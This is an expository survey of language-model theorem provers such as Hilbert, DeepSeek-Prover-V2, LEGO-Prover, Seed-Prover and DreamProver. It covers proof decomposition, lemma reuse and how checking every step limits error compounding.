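
Of the roughly 59 problems that Hilbert gained over the prover alone, about 57 came with a limit of two.

A rough calculation shows why most of the gains might come from the first few levels of splitting. If every sketch has ten subgoals and the system can prove 95% of them directly, each sketch leaves half a subgoal to split on average. The number of open subgoals then halves at each level, and soon few or none are left. If the system could prove only 80% directly, each sketch would leave two subgoals, and the number would double at each level. Real subgoals vary in difficulty, and the ones left unproved are probably the hard ones, but the calculation still suggests that the depth a system needs depends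 heavily on how well it proves subgoals directly.

The depth experiment supports this. Varambally and colleagues repeated it without the reasoner's short proofs (step 8), leaving the prover model to close every subgoal. Hilbert's score still rose with depth, but it needed more levels to reach a similar result. More splitting can thus partly make up for a weaker method of proving leaves.

Splitting accounts for only part of the jump from 75%. At depth zero, the system makes four calls to the prover and never uses the reasoner. Every other setting adds the reasoner, the search of Mathlib and hundreds more calls, and a higher depth limit allows even more. With 8,192 attempts, the prover alone solved about 225 problems, only 17 fewer than Hilbert.

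The tiny gain from deeper levels is also inconclusive, because miniF2F is too easy to show a large one. With a depth limit of two, Hilbert left only four problems unsolved, so solving all of them at greater depth would have added just 1.6 percentage points. A difference of one or two problems could also be luck.

Human-written proofs don't settle how much depth is useful either. Wang and colleagues took their training data from 236,978 theorems whose proofs have 1.5 levels on average and 26 at most. But people often move a difficult step into a separate lemma, whose proof then doesn't count towards the nesting of the theorem that uses it.

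PutnamBench would be a better test. Hilbert's proofs there average 1,454 lines, about six times as many as on miniF2F, and the longest exceeds 15,000. But a long proof doesn't require a deep tree. Delta Prover's proof of an olympiad problem has 83 subproblems on a single level. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Hilbert failed most often when the reasoner attempted short proofs, and Varambally and colleagues suggest allowing more attempts per problem. They kept the depth limit at five throughout, so it is unclear whether these problems need all five levels or would benefit from more.

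## Can a model be trained to decompose proofs by itself?

Hilbert and Delta Prover get their sketches by prompting general-purpose models, and POETRY's model learned to write sketches by imitating human proofs. None of these models is trained on whether its sketches lead to proofs. Reinforcement learning can provide that feedback. The model attempts many problems, a program such as a proof checker scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

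### Credit for a lemma when the theorem fails

A model learns nothing from a theorem that is too hard for it, because every attempt scores zero. In *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) addressed this by also rewarding the model for any lemma it states and proves along the way. Their system, ProD-RL, works in Isabelle.

While writing a proof, the model can state a new lemma between two special markers and use it immediately. It proves the lemma in a separate call, where it may state further lemmas. In one library theorem, adding x to a set A leaves its size unchanged if x is already in A, and otherwise raises it by one. To prove this theorem, the model stated one lemma for each case and combined them in a single line.

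Isabelle checks each proof with `sorry` in place of the lemmas' proofs, so it tests whether the proof works if the lemmas are assumed. A statement gets a reward of 1 if its proof passes and every lemma beneath it also has a proof, and 0 otherwise. In one example, the model had to prove that the shortest path from a point in a graph to itself has length 0. It proposed and proved the lemma that no path between two points is shorter than the shortest one. Its proof of the theorem contained mistakes, but the training still used the lemma.

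Dong and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the chance that the prover can prove a given statement. If a proof of length h passes the check and uses the lemmas l₁, …, lₖ, it enters the training data with the weight

w = γʰ · V(l₁) · … · V(lₖ)

where V is the predicted chance and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that favours short proofs. Two lemmas with predicted chances of 90% and 50% give a weight of 0.45 before the length penalty. A proof that pushes all the difficulty into a hopeless lemma gets a weight near zero. The assembly check cannot tell whether a subgoal is easier than the theorem, and this weight is a rough substitute. Two filters deal with the crudest cases. One discards a proof if a proposed lemma directly implies the theorem, for instance by repeating it, and the other removes lemmas that the proof doesn't need.

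### Better on familiar mathematics

ProD-RL's training theorems came mostly from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), a large collection of Isabelle proofs. Earlier experiments let provers use every lemma that precedes a theorem in its file, including lemmas people had written as steps towards that theorem. Dong and colleagues removed these lemmas. They also chose test files that no training proof referred to. One model solved 45.7% of theorems under the old conditions and 35.7% under the new ones.

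The table compares four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Two were trained only to imitate human proofs, and two also had reinforcement learning. One version in each pair could propose lemmas. "AFP 2023" consists of files that people submitted after the base model's training data was collected. The models had 16 attempts per theorem in the AFP columns and 64 in the miniF2F column.

| Training | Proposes lemmas | AFP test | AFP 2023 | miniF2F test |
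|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | No | 43.4% | 39.4% | 40.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 42.4% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| Imitation | Yes | 40.8% | 36.5% | 39.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (ProD-RL) | Yes | 45.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 40.8% to 45.5%. Part of that gain only recovers what the model lost when it learned to propose lemmas by imitation. ProD-RL beat the best version that proposes no lemmas by 2.1 points on the AFP test set and 0.1 on the newer files, but trailed it by 1.3 on miniF2F. Most of the gain came from theorems whose human proofs have at most two levels of lemmas. Both kinds of model usually failed on theorems with deeper proofs.

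Of the lemmas that ProD-RL proved during training, 37.7% were not in its training data. Some of these only restated a library lemma in different syntax, and Dong and colleagues found that the new lemmas rarely involved complex ideas. On miniF2F, the model failed to propose meaningful lemmas. Dong and colleagues suggest that problems at this level typically don't need decomposition. But DSP's sketches nearly doubled the number of miniF2F problems that its automated prover solved, so it seems at least as likely that practice on library lemmas about sets and graphs didn't teach the model how to split an olympiad problem.

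The approach has still had successors. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which describes a system for proving software correct, names ProD-RL as the most closely related earlier work.

### Turning sketches into training data

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* how the model learned to plan from the output of an external pipeline much like those in the previous sections.

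The pipeline begins with DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that also wrote the sketches for DSP+. It reasons about the theorem in prose and then writes a Lean sketch in which every `have` ends in `sorry`. The model is prompted for only a sketch because general-purpose models struggled to write complete Lean proofs.

A prover model with 7 billion parameters then attempts each subgoal. The pipeline keeps the theorem's hypotheses, replaces its conclusion with the subgoal, and adds all earlier subgoals as premises. For the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, the prover could use the identity `h1` to prove `h2`, even if it had not proved `h1`. When every subgoal has a proof, the pipeline joins them into a proof of the theorem. Ren and colleagues call this procedure recursive, although the steps they describe split each theorem only once.

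To create examples of planning, they selected theorems that the 7B prover had failed to prove whole but whose subgoals it had all proved. They attached each finished proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning about the same theorem, so each example starts with prose, continues with a list of subgoals, and ends with a full formal proof. Hundreds of these examples were enough to start the next stage of training.

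The subgoals also served as practice problems. Ren and colleagues trained their provers by expert iteration, in which the current model attempts unsolved problems and its valid proofs become training data for the next model. If every attempt at a theorem fails, the theorem adds no training data, but the model may still be able to prove some of its subgoals. Ren and colleagues added each subgoal to the problem set in two versions, one with the earlier subgoals as premises and one without. The second version is often harder, since the prover may have to prove those facts again. The resulting curriculum leads from small steps towards whole theorems and, like ProD-RL's reward for lemmas, lets the model learn from theorems it can't yet prove.

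### A reward for keeping to the plan

The main model has 671 billion parameters and starts from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. Ren and colleagues trained it first on the planning examples and on plain Lean proofs from expert iteration, and then by reinforcement learning. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. The training method compares each proof with the others for the same theorem, so the model learns nothing from a theorem if all 32 proofs get the same score. For this stage, the researchers chose difficult theorems that the model could sometimes prove.

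This yes-or-no reward gives a correct proof the same score whether or not it uses the planned subgoals, and during training the finished proofs often departed from the plan. Ren and colleagues therefore added a consistency reward early in reinforcement learning that penalized proofs for leaving out any planned `have`. They report that it improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps, but give no figures for the effect.

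Finally, they trained a new 7B model on outputs the large model had produced during reinforcement learning, then put the smaller model through the same reinforcement learning.

### What the trained model solved

The 671B model solved 61.9% of the 244 miniF2F test problems with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32, and 88.9% (217 problems) with 8,192.

On the validation half of miniF2F, the pipeline of DeepSeek-V3 and the 7B prover solved 220 problems, or 90.2%, over the course of training. Ren and colleagues then ran the 671B model on the remaining 24. It solved two more, which brought the total to 91.0%. That figure is easy to mistake for the large model's own score, but the large model attempted only what the pipeline had left over. Neither percentage is comparable with the 88.9%, because the validation problems were part of the training curriculum. (Lean users later found invalid proofs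 among the published outputs, including one of these 222, according to *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat.)

Ren and colleagues report that the 671B model also solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems, with 1,024 attempts at each. The abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2* gives the number solved as 47.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can also skip the planning and write Lean code directly, depending on the prompt. The 671B model solved 78.3% of the miniF2F test set with 8,192 direct attempts per problem, and more with only 32 attempts when it planned first. Planned outputs are longer, averaging 6,752 tokens against 762, but 32 of them contain only about a thirtieth as much text as 8,192 direct ones, so the better result was not due to generating more text. On PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts in each mode, the model solved 49 problems with planning and 16 without.

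The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, though, because planning includes working out the mathematics in prose as well as choosing subgoals. The final reinforcement learning also targeted the planning mode.

The training problems came mainly from school-level algebra and number theory, and the model scored much lower on other kinds of problems. It solved 37.1% of the test problems in ProofNet, a benchmark drawn from undergraduate textbooks, with 1,024 attempts per problem. On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, it solved 12 of the 77 that Ren and colleagues could test, with 16 attempts per problem. These problems may just be harder, so the lower scores are weaker evidence that the model's skill is narrow than ProD-RL's result on miniF2F.

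### The tree inside one output

The finished model writes the prose, the sketch and the full proof in a single output, without an outside program to extract subgoals or pass them to another model. Ren and colleagues print one such output for a 1992 olympiad problem. The task is to prove that if (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1 for integers 1 < p < q < r, then (p, q, r) is either (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15).

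The model first reasons in prose. It writes

pqr − 1 = k(p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1)

for a positive integer k. Since p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4,

k < p/(p − 1) · q/(q − 1) · r/(r − 1) ≤ 2 · 3/2 · 4/3 = 4

which leaves k = 1, 2 or 3, and the model takes these cases one by one. Some of its algebra is wrong. For k = 3 and p = 3 it derives (3q − 6)(4r − 8) = −47, where the right-hand side should be 20. The left-hand side is at least 72, so there is no solution either way. Lean never checks this part of the output.

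The sketch after this plan summarizes it poorly. Its four subgoals are p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3, r ≥ 4 and the theorem itself, repeated word for word. The closing step is also a `sorry`, so an assembly check of this sketch would establish nothing. A proof could include all four subgoals, as the consistency reward requires, without bounding k. The finished proof does bound k, in further `have` statements nested under the fourth subgoal.

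That proof is about nine pages long. In the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread, the mathematician Floris van Doorn joked that the model had "certainly learned how to break proofs into small steps", and quoted a repetitive passage. In the case k = 2, the proof states p = 2 at least five times. The number of `have` statements is therefore a bad measure of how much the model has decomposed a problem. Van Doorn was still impressed, because some earlier models had done little more than supply a couple of useful facts to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities.

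When a model writes everything in one output, Lean still has to verify every nested claim, but the system can no longer respond to one failed subgoal while keeping the others. If the proof of one subgoal is wrong, the whole attempt fails and the next starts again from the theorem. During training, such a proof scores zero, however many of its subgoals are correct. The proof and the reasoning must also fit within the 32,768 tokens that Ren and colleagues allowed per output in training, whereas Hilbert can spread a proof over many calls.

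Later work tries to recover some of what is lost when a model writes a proof as a single output. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* keeps a reward for the outcome of the whole proof and adds credit for individual tactics, using Lean to identify which steps are sound and where the first failure occurs. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* trains a model to decompose proofs but still divides them into lemmas when the model is in use, on the grounds that the chance of writing a whole proof correctly falls exponentially with its length. Proving by lemmas also helped the model improve further after its training had stalled.

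Hilbert's results are further evidence that the external tree was still useful after training. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B as its prover, Hilbert reached 98.4% on the miniF2F test set, compared with 75.0% for the prover alone. That 75.0% matches the 7B model's score in direct mode. The model reaches 82.0% with planning, so Hilbert's lead over the trained planner is about 16 points instead of 23.

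## Do provers reuse the lemmas they have proved?

Hilbert and Delta Prover may prove hundreds of subgoals for one theorem, but they keep none of them for the next theorem. Mathematicians keep lemmas that might be useful later, and a prover could do the same.

Reusing lemmas can save many attempts. If a prover model succeeds at a lemma once in a hundred attempts, the first proof takes about a hundred attempts, but any later proof can cite the lemma in one line. Reuse is also safe, because a lemma the kernel has accepted holds in every later proof. A library of lemmas can therefore grow to any size without accumulating false claims, whereas one wrong note in ordinary language can mislead every attempt that relies on it.

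### LEGO-Prover's growing library

Wang, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *LEGO-Prover*, built such a library for Isabelle, a year before they introduced POETRY. Their system extends DSP and uses ChatGPT throughout. Its two components, a prover and an "evolver", run at the same time and share the library.

The prover starts from an informal proof. ChatGPT rewrites it in smaller steps and states lemmas that might help, called requests. A search program finds library lemmas similar to the requests and the theorem. ChatGPT then receives up to six of the retrieved lemmas and writes a complete Isabelle file, with its own lemmas before the main proof. Lemmas that pass Isabelle's check join the library, and those that fail become new requests.

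Lemmas written for one problem are usually too specific to help with another, so the evolver tries to generalize them. It picks a lemma and prompts ChatGPT to vary it, for instance by replacing numbers with variables or extracting the key idea. It also tries to prove the outstanding requests. A new lemma joins the library if Isabelle accepts it and its text isn't too close to that of an existing one. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. About half were variations by the evolver, and only 11% came from the prover.

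With human-written drafts and 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 55.3% of miniF2F's validation set and 50.0% of its test set. The best earlier system in the comparison had solved 48.0% and 45.5%. With drafts by GPT-4, LEGO-Prover reached 52.4% and 45.5%, so on the test set it only drew level. (The 57.0% in the paper's abstract pools the validation problems solved with either kind of draft.)

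To measure the library's contribution, Wang, Xin and colleagues removed it along with the evolver. With 50 attempts per validation problem, the score fell from 50.4% to 47.1%, a difference of about eight problems. The gap widened as the library grew, which they took as a sign that the lemmas were helping.

*LEGO-Prover* also examines the solutions to 135 validation problems and finds that 24% drew on retrieved lemmas. About half of these copied a lemma outright, which the model could do "without fear of causing an error". The others imitated a lemma. For example, the model retrieved an induction proof of a formula for 4 · 8 · 12 ⋯ 4n and wrote a similar induction for a product of fractions.

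The paper's example of copying is less impressive. The lemma is that x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for every positive x, and the informal proof begins by reducing the problem to that inequality. Proving the lemma therefore nearly solves the problem, and it is hard to see where else the lemma would help.

### One lemma, reused once

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in the solutions to at least two problems. Copying a lemma into one proof does not show that it is reusable, because the system may have produced it while working on that same problem. The paper searched LEGO-Prover's publicly released logs, which contain the successful final attempts from four runs, covering both halves of miniF2F with both kinds of draft.

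Of the more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 appeared in the prompts for these attempts. One appeared word for word in two solutions, and none in three. Because the model might have edited a lemma while copying it, a second search looked for the lemmas' names and found six that each occurred in two solutions and none that occurred in three.

The logs don't show what happened inside the evolver, and a lemma can help as an example without being copied. To test for this benefit, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem a separate library, so no lemma could pass between problems. They ran the shared-library and separate-library versions twice each on 12 validation problems, using GPT-4o-mini and 50 attempts per problem. Both times, the version with separate libraries solved one fewer problem. In those two cases, the only retrieved lemmas that could have helped were trivial, such as a² ≥ 0.

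This experiment is weak evidence because, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge, 12 problems offer few chances to reuse lemmas from a shared library. The logs are stronger evidence because they come from the original runs. The group suggests that LEGO-Prover gained mainly from self-correction. When the prover fails to prove a lemma, the evolver tries again, which helps with the current problem even if the lemma is never used for another.

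### The same money spent on plain attempts

If LEGO-Prover's advantage came from extra work on each problem, a simpler system with the same budget should do as well. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) compared it with DSP at equal budgets, measured by the price of the model calls. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a DSP attempt with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini. Much of the difference comes from the evolver, which the original experiment without a library had also removed.

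The table gives scores averaged over three runs with human-written drafts. To save money, the more expensive models were run on random samples of the miniF2F test set.

| Model | Problems | DSP | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 244 | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49 | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
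| o3-mini | 24 | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover led on all three samples when it had as many attempts as DSP. At equal cost, it led on only one, by 0.7 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Matching the budgets left LEGO-Prover with only 4 to 17 attempts per problem, which may be too few for its library to become useful. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also extended the DSP runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until they cost about as much as full LEGO-Prover runs, and DSP stayed level or ahead throughout.

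They found no word-for-word reuse in the new runs either. They then looked for looser borrowing by measuring how much of a lemma's text appears, in the same order, in a solution. Lemmas that the model had seen resembled individual solutions more closely than other lemmas from the library did, so the model was evidently using them. But the difference disappeared when they looked for lemmas that resembled at least two solutions. The measure would miss a proof that borrows only the idea or general structure of a lemma.

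In the comparison, LEGO-Prover scored 25.8% with GPT-4o-mini, far below the 50.0% that its developers had reported, whereas DSP performed about as expected. OpenAI had withdrawn the original ChatGPT models, so the original runs could not be repeated exactly. Rewording the prompts made no clear difference. The new runs may understate how well LEGO-Prover originally worked, but this would not explain the lack of reuse in the original logs.

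### A pool of lemmas for one problem

Reuse is easier within a single problem, because every saved lemma is about the objects in that problem. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lean system from the Chinese company ByteDance that saves lemmas for reuse within a problem. Its model writes each lemma as a separate statement before the main theorem, instead of nesting it inside the proof. Lean can then check each lemma separately, and the system can combine lemmas from different attempts. If an attempt fails to prove the theorem, the lemmas it did prove remain available.

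Seed-Prover has three settings. In the light setting, the model corrects each proof up to 8–16 times using Lean's error messages and its own summaries of earlier attempts. The medium setting adds a separate round of attempts for each difficult lemma that the main proof leaves open. When an attempt succeeds, the model receives the result and revises the main proof.

In the heavy setting, Seed-Prover fills a much larger pool before it has any plan for the theorem. It first proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem involves an unknown function, for example, it might conjecture that the function is injective, increasing or periodic. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, adds the proved ones to the pool, and uses them to propose more conjectures. After several days, the pool holds thousands of facts.

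Most of these facts are of no use for the final proof, so Seed-Prover discards lemmas with very short proofs and those that a language model rates as irrelevant. It also favours lemmas that it rarely managed to prove, because Chen and colleagues found that these were often crucial. It then uses a few hundred of the top-ranked lemmas in a final proof attempt, run in the medium setting.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, ByteDance's system solved four of the six problems before the deadline and a fifth afterwards. A separate geometry program solved one of the five, Seed-Prover's medium setting solved another, and its heavy setting solved the remaining three. Seed-Prover also proved 121 of 155 problems from past olympiads, all but one of the miniF2F test problems, and 331 of 657 PutnamBench problems.

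The large pool can explain only a few of these results. Chen and colleagues used only the light and medium settings on PutnamBench, where the medium setting raised the number of problems solved from 201 to 331. On miniF2F, they tried the heavy setting on one remaining unsolved problem in each half and solved one of the two. The olympiad problems are better evidence, but the heavy setting also uses days of computation on each of them, and no experiment gives the same time to a version without a pool.

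### DreamProver's smaller library

Xujie Si, a co-author of both critiques, also worked on *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system meant to avoid LEGO-Prover's failure. It learns a separate Lean library for each area of mathematics from about 100 training problems. Each library is then frozen and tested on other problems.

DreamProver learns in five cycles, each with a "wake" and a "sleep" stage. In the wake stage, a language model tries to prove the training problems using the current library, splitting those it can't prove directly into subgoals. DreamProver collects the theorems and subgoals it proves. In the sleep stage, it groups those with similar descriptions and prompts the model for more general lemmas that would help prove each group. It drops near-duplicates and candidates too unlike the theorems in their group, and keeps a new lemma only if the model can prove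 it. When the library is full, DreamProver removes the least-used lemmas. Fewer than 100 remain, so the entire library fits into a prompt and the system doesn't need a search program to choose from it.

Many of the surviving lemmas are classics. The library for inequalities includes Nesbitt's inequality, which says that for positive a, b and c

a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2

Others, such as the existence of infinitely many primes, are already in Mathlib. Learning them gives Lean users nothing new to cite, but it may still help the model by showing it their exact statements and names.

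The table shows how often the proofs of test problems used these lemmas, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the model.

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proofs using a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

Zhang and colleagues count a lemma as reused if it appears in a single test proof. This is partly fair, because the lemma came from different problems, but earlier critics required it to appear in two solutions. By that stricter rule, the evidence is strong only for inequalities, where 71 proofs used only 35 lemmas. In number theory, 29 lemmas had 37 uses in total, so at most eight were used more than once. In combinatorics, at most four were. Even so, this is far more reuse than anyone found in LEGO-Prover's logs.

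An experiment on the 154 inequality problems tested whether the lemmas made a difference:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full DreamProver | 104 |
| One learning pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| One pass, with LEGO-Prover's style of retrieval | 61 |

Without the grouping step, DreamProver did no better than with no library. Every lemma in the library was valid, but the library became so large that useful lemmas were hard to find.

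DreamProver's results address the criticism about compute less fully. With the same general-purpose model, Hilbert solved 89 of the inequality problems, 16 in number theory and 17 in combinatorics, fewer than DreamProver in each area. Zhang and colleagues report that DreamProver also used 48% fewer tokens on average. A table in their paper implies smaller savings, of 30% to 45%, and these leave out the tokens used to learn the library. With training included, the two systems used about the same number of output tokens on inequalities and number theory, and DreamProver used over 40% more on combinatorics, which had only 43 test problems. The library has to be learned only once, so DreamProver would compare much better if the library were used on thousands of problems. However, these totals count only output tokens, and DreamProver also has to read its library with every prompt.

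Hilbert differs from DreamProver in other ways, including its use of a specialized prover model. A cleaner test would compare DreamProver with and without its library, using the same number of tokens, but Zhang and colleagues don't report token counts for the version without the library.

### Valid but useless

A proof checker verifies that a lemma is correct, but not that it is worth keeping in a library. Isabelle would accept 17 + 25 = 42, 17 + 26 = 43 and so on without end. Such lemmas cannot make a later proof wrong, but they can take space in the prompt from more useful ones. To decide which lemmas to keep, Seed-Prover relies on how hard a lemma was to prove, and DreamProver on how often earlier proofs used it.

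Competition problems may also be a poor place to look for reuse, because each is written to be solved on its own, using well-known results that are mostly in Mathlib already. A saved lemma has many more chances to be useful in a large formalization, such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, where later theorems build on earlier ones.

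## Why does checking every piece stop errors from compounding?

A proof is right only if every step in it is right. Suppose a language model writes a proof of n steps, each right with probability p independently of the others, and nobody checks any of them. The whole proof is then right with probability

pⁿ

If each of n = 50 steps is right with probability p = 0.9, the chance that all of them are right is about 0.5%. This chance falls as the number of fallible steps grows, which is called error compounding. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that if each step is wrong with probability ε, the chance that all n are right is at most e^(−εn), so a chain much longer than 1/ε steps almost certainly contains a mistake.

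### Retrying a step instead of the whole proof

Now add a perfect checker, which examines each step as soon as the model writes it, and allow k tries per step. A step fails only if all k tries fail, so the proof succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

With four tries per step, the chance of completing the proof rises from 0.5% to 99.5%. It still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but each step now succeeds with probability 0.9999 instead of 0.9, and each further try makes a step ten times less likely to fail. A proof of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time with four tries per step and 99.9% of the time with six.

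A checker that looked only at finished proofs would keep out false results just as well, but the system would waste work. Suppose a proof has n = 50 steps and each attempt at a step is correct with probability p = 0.9. If the system can retry each step until it passes, the whole proof takes n/p step attempts on average, or about 56. If it has to write a whole new proof after every failure, it needs 1/pⁿ proofs on average, or about 194, which takes n/pⁿ step attempts, or about 9,700. Abandoning each proof at its first wrong step would reduce this to about 1,930. The rest of the saving comes from keeping the steps that have already passed.

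The figure of 56 makes decomposition look better than it is, because it assumes that the system already knows which 50 steps to prove. *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers* (2026) develops a theory in which provers that don't split can need exponentially more samples, but it also points out that each subgoal has to be found as well as proved. Splitting helps only if it saves more work than finding the subgoals takes. Proof length also still matters. In *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) assume a perfect verifier and bound how far a trained prover can fall short of the best possible one, and this bound grows with the average length of the prover's proofs.

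### Steps and tries are not independent

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the use of the formula pⁿ as an argument against language models to Yann LeCun. He argued in 2023 that a model writing one token at a time must go wrong on long outputs, since each token might be wrong. The paper objects that the tokens aren't independent. A model can look back at what it has written, and its error rate sometimes falls partway through.

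The error rate per step can also rise. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that required no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns.

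Part of the reason is that accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the history also helped the models that don't reason first.

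A recursive prover's design provides some of this protection. Hilbert proves each subgoal in separate model calls, so failed work on one subgoal isn't in the model's context when it works on the next. The protection is incomplete because the correction loops show the model its own broken code, along with Lean's error messages.

Reasoning models can also complete many steps correctly without a checker if the steps are easy. When Sinha and colleagues asked for the whole sum in one answer and required 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in roughly 10,000 steps. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better, but a subgoal in an olympiad proof is much harder than adding a two-digit number.

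For provers, the more damaging assumption is that repeated tries at the same step are independent. The early miniF2F scores showed that they aren't, because some problems are nearly hopeless for a given model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the same pattern for a small language model on the MATH exercises, where ten tries solve 61% of the problems instead of the 96% expected if all were equally hard.

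Subgoals presumably vary in the same way, and this brings compounding back in another form. Suppose the prover can't prove one subgoal in a hundred, however often it tries. Then only about 60% of sketches with 50 subgoals would be free of such subgoals, and almost none with 1,000 would be. The checker still guarantees that any finished proof is right, but the system will rarely finish a large one by retrying alone. It also has to be able to split or replace the subgoals it gets stuck on.

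### A checker that is sometimes wrong

So far the checker has been perfect. Let f be its false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong step, and suppose it still accepts every right one. On any try, the system gets an accepted right step with probability p and an accepted wrong step with probability (1 − p)f. An accepted step is therefore wrong with probability

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

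For p = 0.9 and f = 0.05, about 0.55% of accepted steps are wrong. The chance that all accepted steps are correct is then about 76% for 50 steps and about 0.4% for 1,000. For a 99% chance that all 1,000 are correct, f would have to be below about one in 11,000.

Retrying doesn't help here, since the system stops once the checker accepts a step. On hard steps, retrying even does harm. If the model is right only half the time, 4.8% of the steps the same checker accepts are wrong, and the chance that 50 accepted steps are all correct is about 9%. If the model is right one time in ten, nearly a third of accepted steps are wrong.

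Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in programming, where the checkers were the unit tests that come with two sets of exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. A unit test runs a program on particular inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a wrong program passes if the tests miss its mistake. One exercise was to pick the positive numbers out of a list. One solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

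Stroebl and colleagues reran the passing programs on much larger sets of tests and treated those results as the truth. Whatever the budget, resampling can't raise accuracy above the share of passing programs that are correct. For many weaker models, this limit was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries are worth making if accepting a wrong program does damage. With a gain of 1 for a correct program and a loss of 4 for a wrong one, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared, even with free computation. The model solves the easy exercises in its first few tries. Later tries go to the hard ones, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. A prover that keeps retrying its hardest subgoals would run the same risk if its checker could accept wrong proofs. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers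 as "oracle" verifiers, which, occasional bugs aside, never accept a wrong answer.

The false acceptance rate also depends on the model being checked. Iyengar reports that wrong HumanEval programs by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, pass the original tests 1.5% of the time, while GPT-4o's wrong programs pass 31% of the time. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. This is compatible with the finding that a weaker model's passing programs are wrong more often, because the weaker model writes more wrong programs overall. For example, take a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, and a strong one with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31. By the formula above, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

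Language models used as judges are far more lenient than unit tests. Iyengar analysed eight such judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a selection of the MATH problems. On average, they accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates and p = 0.9, 50 accepted steps would all be right about 5% of the time, which is ten times the chance without checking but still too low to rely on.

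Asking more judges didn't solve the problem, because their mistakes overlap. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single call did. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a majority vote accepted fewer wrong answers, so whether more judges help has to be measured case by case.

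### A false subgoal that passes the assembly check

A perfect checker still leaves a way to get stuck. Take the claim from earlier that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a, and suppose that the reasoner proposes a single subgoal:

10a ≤ 28a²

Since 28a² is less than 28a² + 1, the theorem follows from the subgoal, and the sketch passes the assembly check. But the subgoal is false. At a = 0.1, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.28. The subgoal fails exactly when a is between 0 and 5/14, so testing whole numbers would not reveal the error.

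If a subgoal is false, no number of retries will prove it. The probability p that a single attempt succeeds is zero, so the probability of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, is also zero for every k.

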